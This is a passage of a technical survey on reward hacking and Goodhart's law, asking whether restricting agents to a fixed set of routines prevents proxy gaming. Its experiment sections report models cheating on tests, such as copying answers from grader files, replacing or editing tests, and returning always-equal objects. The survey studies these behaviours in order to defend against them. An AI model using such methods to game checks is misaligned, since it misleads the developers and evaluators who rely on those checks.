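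Designers generally want a proxy that is both safe and simpler than the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification if it keeps all the true reward's ties, reverses none of its preferences and adds at least one new tie. Their Theorem 3 gives the condition for a non-trivial simplification to exist over a finite set of policies. Each tie that the proxy must keep is a linear equation in its rewards. If these equations leave only the overall scale free, every simplification is trivial. If they leave more freedom, the designer can again find a non-trivial simplification by moving gradually from the true reward to its negative and stopping at the first new tie.

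A more varied set of policies tends to impose more of these equations, so a narrower repertoire leaves more room for a simple proxy. But even a tiny set can leave very little room for one. The paper gives an example with two situations and two actions, and so four deterministic policies. A non-trivial reward can make two of the four tie, but any reward that makes three tie makes all four tie.

### Choosing among routines at random

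The protection from a finite repertoire also depends on how the agent chooses from it. In the example of the robot with four nested plans and the attic-only proxy, with nobody asleep in the attic, the robot might be allowed to pick a plan at random when it starts and then carry it out. If it cleans all the rooms with probability 2/3 and otherwise does nothing, its expected proxy score is 2/3 and its expected true reward is 2. If it always cleans only the attic, it gets 1 on both. The attic-only policy therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable again even though the robot never leaves its repertoire.

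Skalse and colleagues give a general argument of this kind for policies that can depend on the past, and it carries over to any finite repertoire whose routines the agent can mix at the start of a run. Suppose two rewards are non-trivial and unhackable over all such mixtures. Among the routines that do best on the first reward, let $\pi^*$ be one that does best on the second. Any routine that beat $\pi^*$ on the second reward would do worse on the first, which would make the pair hackable, so $\pi^*$ is best under both. By the same reasoning, some routine $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both.

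Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that runs $\pi^*$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. Its expected reward is a weighted average,

$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_\perp),$$

which rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. So for any policy $\pi$ there is exactly one $\alpha$ with $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi_\alpha)$ and exactly one $\beta$ with $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi_\beta)$. Suppose $\alpha < \beta$, and let $\delta$ be the midpoint between them. Then

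$$J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi_\alpha) < J_1(\pi_\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi_\beta) > J_2(\pi_\delta),$$

so the rewards rank $\pi$ and $\pi_\delta$ in opposite orders. If $\alpha > \beta$, both inequalities flip and the result is the same. The only escape is $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy. But then both rewards place each policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, which makes them equivalent.

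For the robot, $\pi^*$ is cleaning all the rooms and $\pi_\perp$ is doing nothing. On the scale from $\pi_\perp$ to $\pi^*$, the attic plan is a third of the way up in true reward and at the top in proxy reward, so $\alpha = 1/3$, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 2/3$. These values give the mixture above.

Picking a policy at random at the start is different from randomizing at every step. In a hallway, an agent that flips a coin once and then keeps going left or right will reach an end, while one that flips a coin at every step wanders. This difference is why Theorem 1 needs a separate proof. However, both kinds of randomness can produce the same set of visit counts. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the visit counts of all policies are exactly the weighted averages of the visit counts of deterministic policies.

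Randomizing between routines can't raise an agent's best score, since a mixture scores the average of the routines in it. An agent that always picks its top-scoring routine has no reason to mix. But learning agents commonly start by choosing at random and drift towards whatever scores well. If the robot began with the 2/3 mixture and drifted towards always cleaning the attic, its proxy score would rise by half and its true reward would fall by half. Language models also usually sample their outputs, including their choice of routine. A designer who relies on the finite-set result needs a selection rule that always picks the same routine in the same situation.

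Letting an agent randomize between policies does not always make gaming possible. If the robot may randomize only between the attic plan and the attic-and-bedroom plan, every mixture scores 1 on the attic-only proxy, so the proxy never reverses the true ranking of two mixtures. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example of an infinite policy set over which a simpler proxy is safe. They leave open which infinite sets without an open subset have this property.

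### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a single reversal makes a pair of reward functions hackable even if no learner would find the policies involved. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change instead, which would earn a very low dishwashing score and a very high true reward. That reversal is no cause for concern, but they do worry about simple policies with a low proxy score and a high true reward, because an agent may find these early in training and win its designers' trust before further optimization makes it worse.

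In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, most hackable proxies did no such damage. The researchers paired random true rewards with random proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, and gradually increased the pressure to optimize the proxy. Since their agents could randomize freely, Theorem 1 implies that nearly all of these proxies were hackable. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the proxies weren't designed for a purpose, this figure doesn't estimate how often real ones go wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that you can't tell whether the resulting policy will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic just from knowing that a true reward and its proxy form a hackable pair.

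Several later papers therefore weaken the definition. One way is to ignore small reversals, as Skalse and colleagues themselves suggest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for a related problem, in which the agent has the right reward but inaccurate predictions of what its actions will do. It counts a reversal only if both gaps exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the predicted probabilities are wrong by at most $\delta$. Then no such reversal can occur over any set of policies if the agent's effective planning horizon is shorter than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, that limit is ten steps. For this kind of error, at least, shortening the planning horizon can therefore be an alternative to restricting the agent's policies.

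Another option is to compare fewer policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repair a proxy by asking which is better, a run from the agent trained on the proxy or a run from a reference policy. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference, so the repaired proxy is unhackable over those two policies. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind, and they acknowledge that people may not judge whole runs that way. The guarantee covers only those two policies, but they are the ones a designer needs to compare when choosing between the new agent and the old one.

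Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, change the definition of hacking more substantially. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that arise under some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Hacking means that an agent optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive normally. A fleet of self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the other drivers stuck.

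Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $\tilde{G}$ and $G$ be the new policy's gains over the base policy on the proxy and the true reward, each in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde{G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visit counts depart from those of the base policy. With $r = 0.8$, $\tilde{G} = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the true reward must improve by at least half a standard deviation. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. If the new policy does things the base policy never does, the bound doesn't apply at all.

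When they penalized this departure during training, the traffic agent's true reward was about −1,150, compared with −2,280 for the base policy and −57,380 for an agent trained without the penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition by training against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward, so no single proxy has to be trusted.

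A repertoire taken from existing practice should help keep $\chi^2$ small, but approving each step separately is not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy in a simulation of diabetes treatment that, at each moment, was only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin. Over time, these small differences pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

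## What happens when the agent picks the routine with the best score

An agent that picks the highest-scoring routine in its repertoire is still optimizing the proxy. The damage this could do depends on the number of routines and the kind of errors in the score.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has three equally good routines and scores each with a random error that averages zero. No individual score is biased, but the agent picks the highest, which usually belongs to a routine whose error happened to be positive. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the winning score is on average 0.85 too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after the title of a 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of that paper's simulation results, including those for three options that differ in value. When the true values are one standard deviation apart,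 the winner is overrated by 0.54 on average and is the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, it is overrated by 0.07 and is the best option 98% of the time.

The longer the list of routines, the more the winner is overrated, though the effect grows slowly. With ten equally good routines, the winner is overrated by about 1.54 standard deviations. This rises to 2.51 with 100 routines and 4.86 with a million.

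This sounds like an argument for short menus. But if the routines really are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the luckiest one. It only expects too much. To find out whether a longer menu does any harm, we have to let the true values vary as well. Suppose they are normal with variance $\sigma_V^2$, and the errors are independent of them and normal with variance $\sigma_X^2$. If $m_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ standard normal draws (1.54 for ten, and so on), the winner's expected true value is

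$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}}\; m_n .$$

The expected true value of the best-scoring routine always rises with $n$. If the true values and the errors both have variance 1, it is 1.09 with ten routines and 3.44 with a million, compared with 0 for an average routine. The agent overrates its choice by more as $n$ grows, but it still does better with more routines to choose from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* draws the same conclusion from a similar formula, which implies that the true reward must keep rising with the proxy if this is the proxy's only kind of error. So normally distributed error alone doesn't justify limiting the agent to a few routines.

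The agent can also correct the overrating with less work by using Bayes' rule to pull each score towards the average, with noisier scores pulled further. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat because the agent can make this correction. The correction matters most when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. A new routine scores 2 with an error variance of 1, and an established one scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. The corrected estimates are 1.0 and 1.2, so the agent should pick the established routine.

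### When the errors have heavy tails

The result is different if the score is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth has a heavy tail, whereas adult height has a light one, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study an agent that accepts only options whose proxy score exceeds a rising threshold. They assume that the score's error is independent of the true value. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, expected true value falls back to the average of all the options, because nearly every option above the threshold got there through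 its error.

A finite repertoire cannot have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because its errors have a maximum, but Kwa and colleagues note that in practice it matters whether some of them are large enough. In specification gaming, the score is often roughly right for most policies and very wrong for a few, such as circling a lagoon in a boat race. As a simple model, suppose the errors are normal as before, with both variances equal to 1, but each routine also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a loophole. A loophole reduces the routine's true value to 0 and gives it a higher score than any routine without one. The winner's expected true value is then $0.999^n$ times what it would be without loopholes.

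| Number of routines | True value of the winner, normal error only | True value of the winner, with rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

With ten routines, the loopholes hardly matter. With 1,000, the agent would do better if most of its menu were removed, and with 10,000 it almost certainly picks a loophole. If the loopholes were harmful rather than just worthless, the value of the agent's pick would start to decline at a smaller menu size and would fall below zero. This is a much better argument for a short menu than the optimizer's curse, but it depends on how common loopholes are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

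El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, give a rough threshold based on the correlation $\rho$ between the proxy and the goal. If the error has a thick enough tail, keeping a fraction of the options smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. Picking the best of $n$ routines is like keeping the top $1/n$, so a correlation of 0.9 would justify a menu of about two routines, and 0.99 about seven. A menu of 100 would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the error is normal, their formula suggests that a correlation of 0.99 remains useful down to about one option in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is therefore a very poor guide to how long a menu can safely be.

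The evidence is mixed on which kind of error real scores have. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, networks trained to predict how highly people would rate text. When one of these models scored 16,000 responses from a chatbot, the scores were approximately normally distributed. A direct search for text with extreme scores found nothing above about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. But an agent that can access its scorer can get a high score in other ways, such as replacing the grading program, as o3 did in METR's tests.

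*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested something close to menu size. In a method called best-of-$n$, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one that a proxy reward model scores highest. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true score. The researchers increased $n$ up to 60,000, and the true score rose at first and then fell. It fitted the curve

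$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The larger the proxy model, the smaller $\beta$ was, so a better score can support a longer menu.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, so they suspect that such declines happen because the error depends on the true value. They give an example in which this causes trouble even with normal errors. Suppose true values are normal with variance 1, and the score is exact for any option whose true value is above 1 or below −1. For options in between, the score has a normal error with variance 4. A score of 5 is then far more likely to come from a mediocre option with a lucky error than from one that is really worth 5. As the minimum score for selection rises, the expected true value of the options that meet it goes to 0. So a designer can't rule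 out this problem just by checking that the scores are unbiased and have light tails.

### Quantilizers and the $n$-times bound

An agent can also use the score without always taking the top option. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer. A quantilizer needs a base distribution $\gamma$ that its designers trust, such as how often competent people take each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the best-scoring action that people ever take.

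Its guarantee follows from one property. Discarding everything outside the top fraction $q$ multiplies the probability of any remaining action by at most $1/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of action $a$, meaning any harm that the score leaves out, and let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c].$$

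An agent that samples from the top 10% therefore has an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is. *Another view of quantilizers* shows that a quantilizer is the best choice when the proxy is accurate on average over the base distribution and an adversary has placed the errors where they do the most damage.

If a designer trusts $n$ routines equally, always picking the one with the highest score does at most $n$ times their average harm. Each routine has a weight of $1/n$, so the top $1/n$ of the distribution is the highest-scoring routine, and always picking it is quantilizing with $q = 1/n$. The bound also follows directly, because no routine can do more harm than all $n$ put together. If four routines do 0, 0, 0 and 8 units of harm, the average is 2 and the worst the agent can do is 8.

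The bound holds for any proxy, however bad, and needs no assumption about tails. It is quite reassuring for four routines with a low average cost, but nearly useless for 1,000 unless the average is tiny. It also depends on how often people use each routine. If clerks waive a fee once in 10,000 cases, an agent that always waives it may multiply the usual cost by 10,000, even if it has only three other routines to choose from.

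*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses the bound to derive a minimum for the quantilizer's expected true reward. If the hidden cost averages $k$ under the base distribution, that minimum is the expected score minus $k/q$. Suppose people average a score of 10 with a hidden cost of 0.4, for a true reward of 9.6. If the top 10% of their actions average a score of 15, sampling from them guarantees an expected true reward of at least $15 - 4 = 11$. If the top 1% average 17, the guaranteed minimum falls to $17 - 40 = -23$. Past some point, greater selectivity raises the bound on hidden cost by more than it raises the score.

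The guarantee fails if the score can also leave out unlimited benefits. A few actions with enormous hidden benefits could then offset equally enormous hidden harms from the actions that score well, so the base distribution would still look fine on average. Carey shows that only plain imitation has any guarantee in that case.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, by ranking human demonstrations on a flawed score and training agents to imitate the highest-scoring ones. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leaned. Agents trained with reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks and got less true reward than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two. The protection from staying close to human behaviour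 was therefore much clearer than any gain from using the score.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. An agent that picks the best of 20 routines five times in a row can reach any of $20^5$ sequences, so the bound on the cost of the whole run rises from 20 times the average to 3.2 million times. The bound stays at 20 times the average if the total cost is the sum of the costs of the steps and no choice affects what later choices cost. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under a cost-independence assumption and gives an efficient algorithm. That assumption is hard to defend for agents like the file assistant discussed earlier, because finding a file is harmless until the agent moves it to a public drive.

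### When the trusted behaviour is learned by imitation

Quantilizers and similar methods need a base distribution, and for most jobs nobody has written one down. The usual substitute is a model trained to predict what people do. Companies train language models in roughly this way. They start from a model that imitates human text, then use reinforcement learning to raise a score, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The penalty generally uses the KL divergence, which measures, in nats, how much evidence an observer would get on average that the new policy rather than the old one was acting. A budget of $k$ nats lets the new policy always do something that the imitator does once in $e^k$ runs. With 10 nats, that is something the imitator does once in about 22,000 runs. Always picking one of $n$ equally weighted routines takes $\ln n$ nats, or about 1.4 for a menu of four.

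Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that an agent can stay close to a model that imitates people and still act unlike those people. A good predictor is uncertain what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. An agent searching for a high score can then seek out those actions. Suppose a careful clerk would never delete a client's records, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that quantilizes the imitator's behaviour at 10% can take an action up to ten times as often as the imitator would, so it may delete the records 1 time in 100, even though ten times the clerk's own rate is zero.

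The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy can score nearly optimally while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how simply a program can describe the event and the objective, and it doesn't depend on the amount of training data. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and it does so extremely slowly. No real system works like this predictor, but the underlying problem doesn't depend on the idealization, because any predictor that represents its uncertainty accurately must leave some probability on things it hasn't ruled out.

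Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, while Mixtral played the student and also served as the imitator. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the scorer rated the student's silence as neutral. Once this pattern had started, Mixtral predicted that it would continue, so the agent used most of its budget on the first few silences and almost none on the rest. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. A separate language model rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. The behaviour was harmless, but the researchers doubt that it would occur in even one in 22,000 real conversations.

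A repertoire written by an engineer avoids part of this problem. The agent has zero probability of choosing a routine that isn't on the list, and optimization can't change that. But the problem remains wherever a learned model fills in the details. If a model extracts the list from records of past work, the list may include routines that nobody would use. If "summarize an article" calls a language model trained against a score, the agent can drift towards strange summaries while using only routines on its list.

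Cohen and colleagues instead propose an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. In effect, doubt about what the person would do triggers an escalation routine. If one of the models is correct, the agent can't take an action that the person would never take. In theory, the requests for help also become rare over time. But when the proposal was published, nobody knew how to build a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues could not run experiments.

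### Choosing without a score

A fixed link from situation to routine avoids these problems at the moment of choice because it doesn't compare scores. This can matter more than the number of routines. For example, when the data-entry agent with four routines finds an empty file, it could record an invented answer or report the problem to a person. The loose checker would accept the invented answer, so recording it scores higher. An agent that chooses by score will game this task every time, even with only four routines and no random error. An agent with the rule "if the file is empty, report it" will report the problem instead.

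The drawback is that the agent can't use whatever real information the score contains. In the example with normal errors, choosing the best-scoring of 100 routines was worth 1.77, while a link set without any knowledge of the routines would be worth 0. A link set by someone who understands the job should do much better than 0, and may do better than the score. The agent can still run the wrong routine if it misjudges the situation. If a language model classifies the situation and was rewarded for high scores in training, it may learn to classify cases in whatever way leads to the high-scoring routine. Developers can also reintroduce the optimizer's curse if they set the links by comparing test scores.

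A designer can combine the two methods. For example, an agent might have 40 routines but be allowed only three in any given situation, with the score deciding among those. Then $n$ is 3, so with equally good routines and standard normal errors the winner is overrated by 0.85 on average, compared with 2.16 for a free choice among all 40. The multiplier in the $n$-times bound also falls from 40 to 3. The initiation sets of options, which specify where each option may start, can impose this restriction.

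### Which Goodhart effects a short menu weakens

A short menu reduces regressional Goodhart, in which picking the best score favours routines that scored well by luck. This is the weakest reason to want a short menu, because shortening the menu removes good routines along with lucky ones. Correcting the scores for noise deals with the overrating and keeps the good routines.

A fixed repertoire helps most against extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes a system to where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outputs avoid this problem and that optimizing too hard leads away from the typical. A few routines drawn from ordinary practice are unlikely to include an extreme one. This protection depends on where the routines came from, because a list of the ten highest-scoring routines out of a million is also short but consists entirely of extremes.

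The contents of the routines can also limit how extreme the result gets. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem that, for agents with limited resources, maximizing a proxy drives every good thing the proxy omits to its lowest possible level. In one example, true value is $x + y$, resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy counts only $x$. Starting from $x = y = 3$, with a true value of 6, the agent ends up at $y = 0$ with a true value of about 4.25. If every routine on the menu guaranteed that $y$ is at least 2, the agent would stop at $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, and the true value would still be 6. For the data-entry agent, such a floor might be a check against the source document in every routine for recording an answer.

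Causal Goodhart, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, can occur even when the agent has very few routines. Help desk staff close a ticket once they have solved the problem, so a closed ticket usually means a solved problem. But an agent with two routines, "investigate" and "close the ticket", can raise the number of closed tickets without solving anything. The designer has to notice that closing a ticket is different from solving the problem, and either make closing a ticket depend on investigating it or stop using the count as the score.

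In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. The number of routines on the menu then matters less than whether any of them can access the scorer. A fixed menu does little to prevent manipulation by other people, and may make it easier. If customers learn that a certain phrase always triggers the refund routine, some will use it even when nothing is wrong with their order.

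## Experiments that narrowed what agents could do

No published experiment seems to compare how often an agent confined to a fixed repertoire and an open-ended agent game the same task. The closest experiments each restrict one thing, such as how finely an agent can act, which files it can open, or whether it can skip a step. They give good evidence that removing a known exploit works, but much less evidence about removing an agent's general freedom, as a fixed repertoire does.

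### Coarse actions and short lists of actions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether agents game more as the space of policies they can effectively search grows. They wrote nine misspecified proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, dosing insulin for a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward. With larger neural networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

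Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied the actions available to the agent, which is what a repertoire would restrict. In the traffic task, the agent sets the acceleration of the self-driving cars, and the true reward favours short commutes and gentle driving. The researchers rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, so a larger step left the agent fewer settings. As the steps got finer, the true reward fell while the proxy reward the agent was trained on stayed roughly constant. This is encouraging for fixed repertoires, but it comes from one task at one network size, and the agent still picked a new acceleration at every moment rather than following a routine.

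The pandemic task suggests that giving an agent few actions does not stop it from gaming its score. The agent has three actions, since each day it can raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, out of five levels. Under a proxy that gave too little weight to public health, larger networks did no worse on the true reward. But when the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions, larger networks imposed them much earlier, before hospitals showed any sign of an outbreak. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell sharply because it counted the unrest that such early restrictions might cause. The agent's behaviour was gaming by the researchers' definitions, although some people would call its policy good public health, and under a different true reward it would have been.

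The agent could do so because the exploit depended on timing. Choosing one of three actions each day for 30 days allows $3^{30}$ sequences, or about 206 trillion, all made up of actions a health official might take. Removing any of the three would severely limit the agent without addressing the problem. A designer could instead limit when each action may start, for example by allowing new restrictions only once hospital admissions pass a threshold. That rule would have blocked the early restrictions, whether or not they were a good idea.

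The Riverraid results also suggest that the number of available actions doesn't predict much in these tasks. The agent has eighteen actions, six times as many, yet larger networks did not reduce the true reward under either of the game's two proxies, although longer training did under one of them. Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game carried on, and they scored very well because the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting.

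Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a case small enough to analyse completely. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells containing four piles of dirt and a bin. It has six actions: four directions of movement, "vacuum", which picks up dirt or drops it in the bin, and "cover", which puts a rug over dirt. The proxy reward is a sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, and the true reward is the number of piles delivered to the bin. An agent trained on the proxy learned to cover dirt. In its final run it covered two piles, delivered none, and scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy.

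The agent didn't need to game the task to score well. Over 20 random layouts, a handwritten policy that covers every pile with the rug averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and one that delivers the dirt to the bin averaged 23.9. But covering a pile takes one action, while delivering it takes a trip to the dirt, a pickup, a trip to the bin and a drop. An agent that starts by acting at random will happen to cover a pile long before it completes a delivery.

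Osei's remedy keeps all six actions but, during training, deducts two points each time the agent covers dirt and two more if the run ends while it is still carrying some. The retrained agent also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two piles. This shows that the combined remedy can work on one layout, but not that the penalties alone were responsible, because the second agent also trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

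The more useful part of the study is a piece of bookkeeping. Every pile that disappears from the sensor has either reached the bin, gone under a rug, or ended the run in the robot's hands. So

$$\text{piles cleared from the sensor} = \text{piles delivered} + \text{piles covered or still carried}.$$

For the retrained agent, this gives $3 = 2 + 1$. The agent covered nothing, so it must have finished the run holding a pile, although Osei writes that it abandoned none.

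Osei leaves blocking the actions outright to future work, but the equation implies that without "cover" the robot could hide at most one pile from the sensor, because it can carry only one at a time. If the sensor then detected none of the four piles, the robot must have delivered at least three of them, however it was trained. This is a much stronger guarantee than a penalty gives, but as with the coils in the fusion reactor, the designer has to know what to remove.

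A repertoire might avoid that problem by combining the actions into a single routine, such as "fetch the nearest pile and put it in the bin", which the robot must always complete. The designer wouldn't have to think of rugs to write this routine, because it describes what a cleaner does. What the robot had cleaned could then differ from what its sensor recorded only if it was still carrying a pile when time ran out. The improvement over the six actions, which allowed gaming, would come from running the steps together, and neither Osei nor Pan and colleagues tested that.

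### Hiding and locking the tests

Programming agents often cheat by exploiting a file that a researcher can hide or lock. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two standard collections of programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. The researchers told agents to follow the instructions over the tests, so any agent that passed had cheated.

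Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for SWE-bench, a collection of bugs from real software projects, and for a set of short, self-contained problems, so that agents could pass only by cheating. When they added tests to SWE-bench that contradicted the existing ones, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. When they instead changed a single expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the short problems. These figures therefore don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

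By default, the agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, since an agent that can't see an absurd test doesn't know which wrong answer will pass. But it also hurt performance on the original, solvable tasks, where agents use the tests to check their work. Read-only access restored that performance and prevented agents from cheating by rewriting the tests.

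How much read-only access to the tests helps depends on how a model cheats. The Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests, so read-only access was very effective for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, only one of which touches the test file. The other three were recognising a test's exact input and returning the expected answer, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and counting how often a function had run so that it could answer differently the second time. All three are ordinary code, so a routine called "write the function" would permit them.

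Other files are useful only for cheating. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models on multi-step tasks that can all be solved honestly, such as building a data pipeline, analysing server logs and speeding up a program. One task requires the agent to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight commands when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 used two commands. It listed the folder, noticed a grader file containing the answers, and copied them. When Thaman hid the grader's files from the agent, o3 did the task honestly.

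Thaman tested four such measures, separately and together, against a baseline meant to resemble common practice.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomized file names or markers | 5.2% |
| Checks that each step really happened | 4.4% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% |
| Protected grading files and strict checking of output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 that the measures achieve together, so the measures must catch some of the same exploits. But no single measure comes close to the combined reduction. The agents completed 83.2% of tasks without the protections and 82.8% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

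Hiding the tests hindered honest agents, but hiding the answer file did not, because honest agents use the tests and don't need the answers. Similarly, a designer can leave out of a repertoire anything that honest work never uses without hindering that work. But much of what an agent can do, like using the tests, is useful for both the job and the exploit.

Thaman removed about seven-eighths of the cheating by closing particular exploits. The protected agents still had a command line and Python, and could write whatever they liked in their working folders, so the result shouldn't be counted as a success for fixed repertoires. On these tasks, a fixed repertoire could have removed at most the remaining 0.8 points of cheating, and would probably have reduced successful work by more than 0.4 points.

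The argument for a repertoire has to rest on its ability to block exploits that nobody has found yet. Thaman's protections target known methods of cheating. The rules that flag exploits are also based on known methods, so the true rates may be higher than reported. Thaman also expects diminishing returns from such hardening as models find subtler exploits. No experiment has yet measured how often a list of approved routines blocks unanticipated exploits.

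### Removing an action during training

The closest thing to a controlled test of a smaller repertoire restricted a single action. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to solve programming problems, rewarding code that passed the tests. Some copies of each model could rewrite the function that ran the tests, though nobody suggested it, and others could not. After training, the researchers let every copy rewrite the function and watched what it did.

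| | Phi-4-mini, trained with the ability | Phi-4-mini, trained without it | Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the ability | Llama-3.2-3B, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that hacked the tests | 99.9% | 2.5% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Problems solved when hacking was impossible | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Preventing the models from replacing the tests made them both more honest and better at programming, although there is usually a trade-off between the two. This happened because a model that can earn full reward by replacing the tests gets little training in writing code that works.

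The models with access tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, but their own code failed the new tests they wrote. They went back to solving problems for a while, but had little success because the problems were hard. After about 25 steps they returned to the tests and replaced them with lines that print a message and check nothing. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to cheating, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still did.

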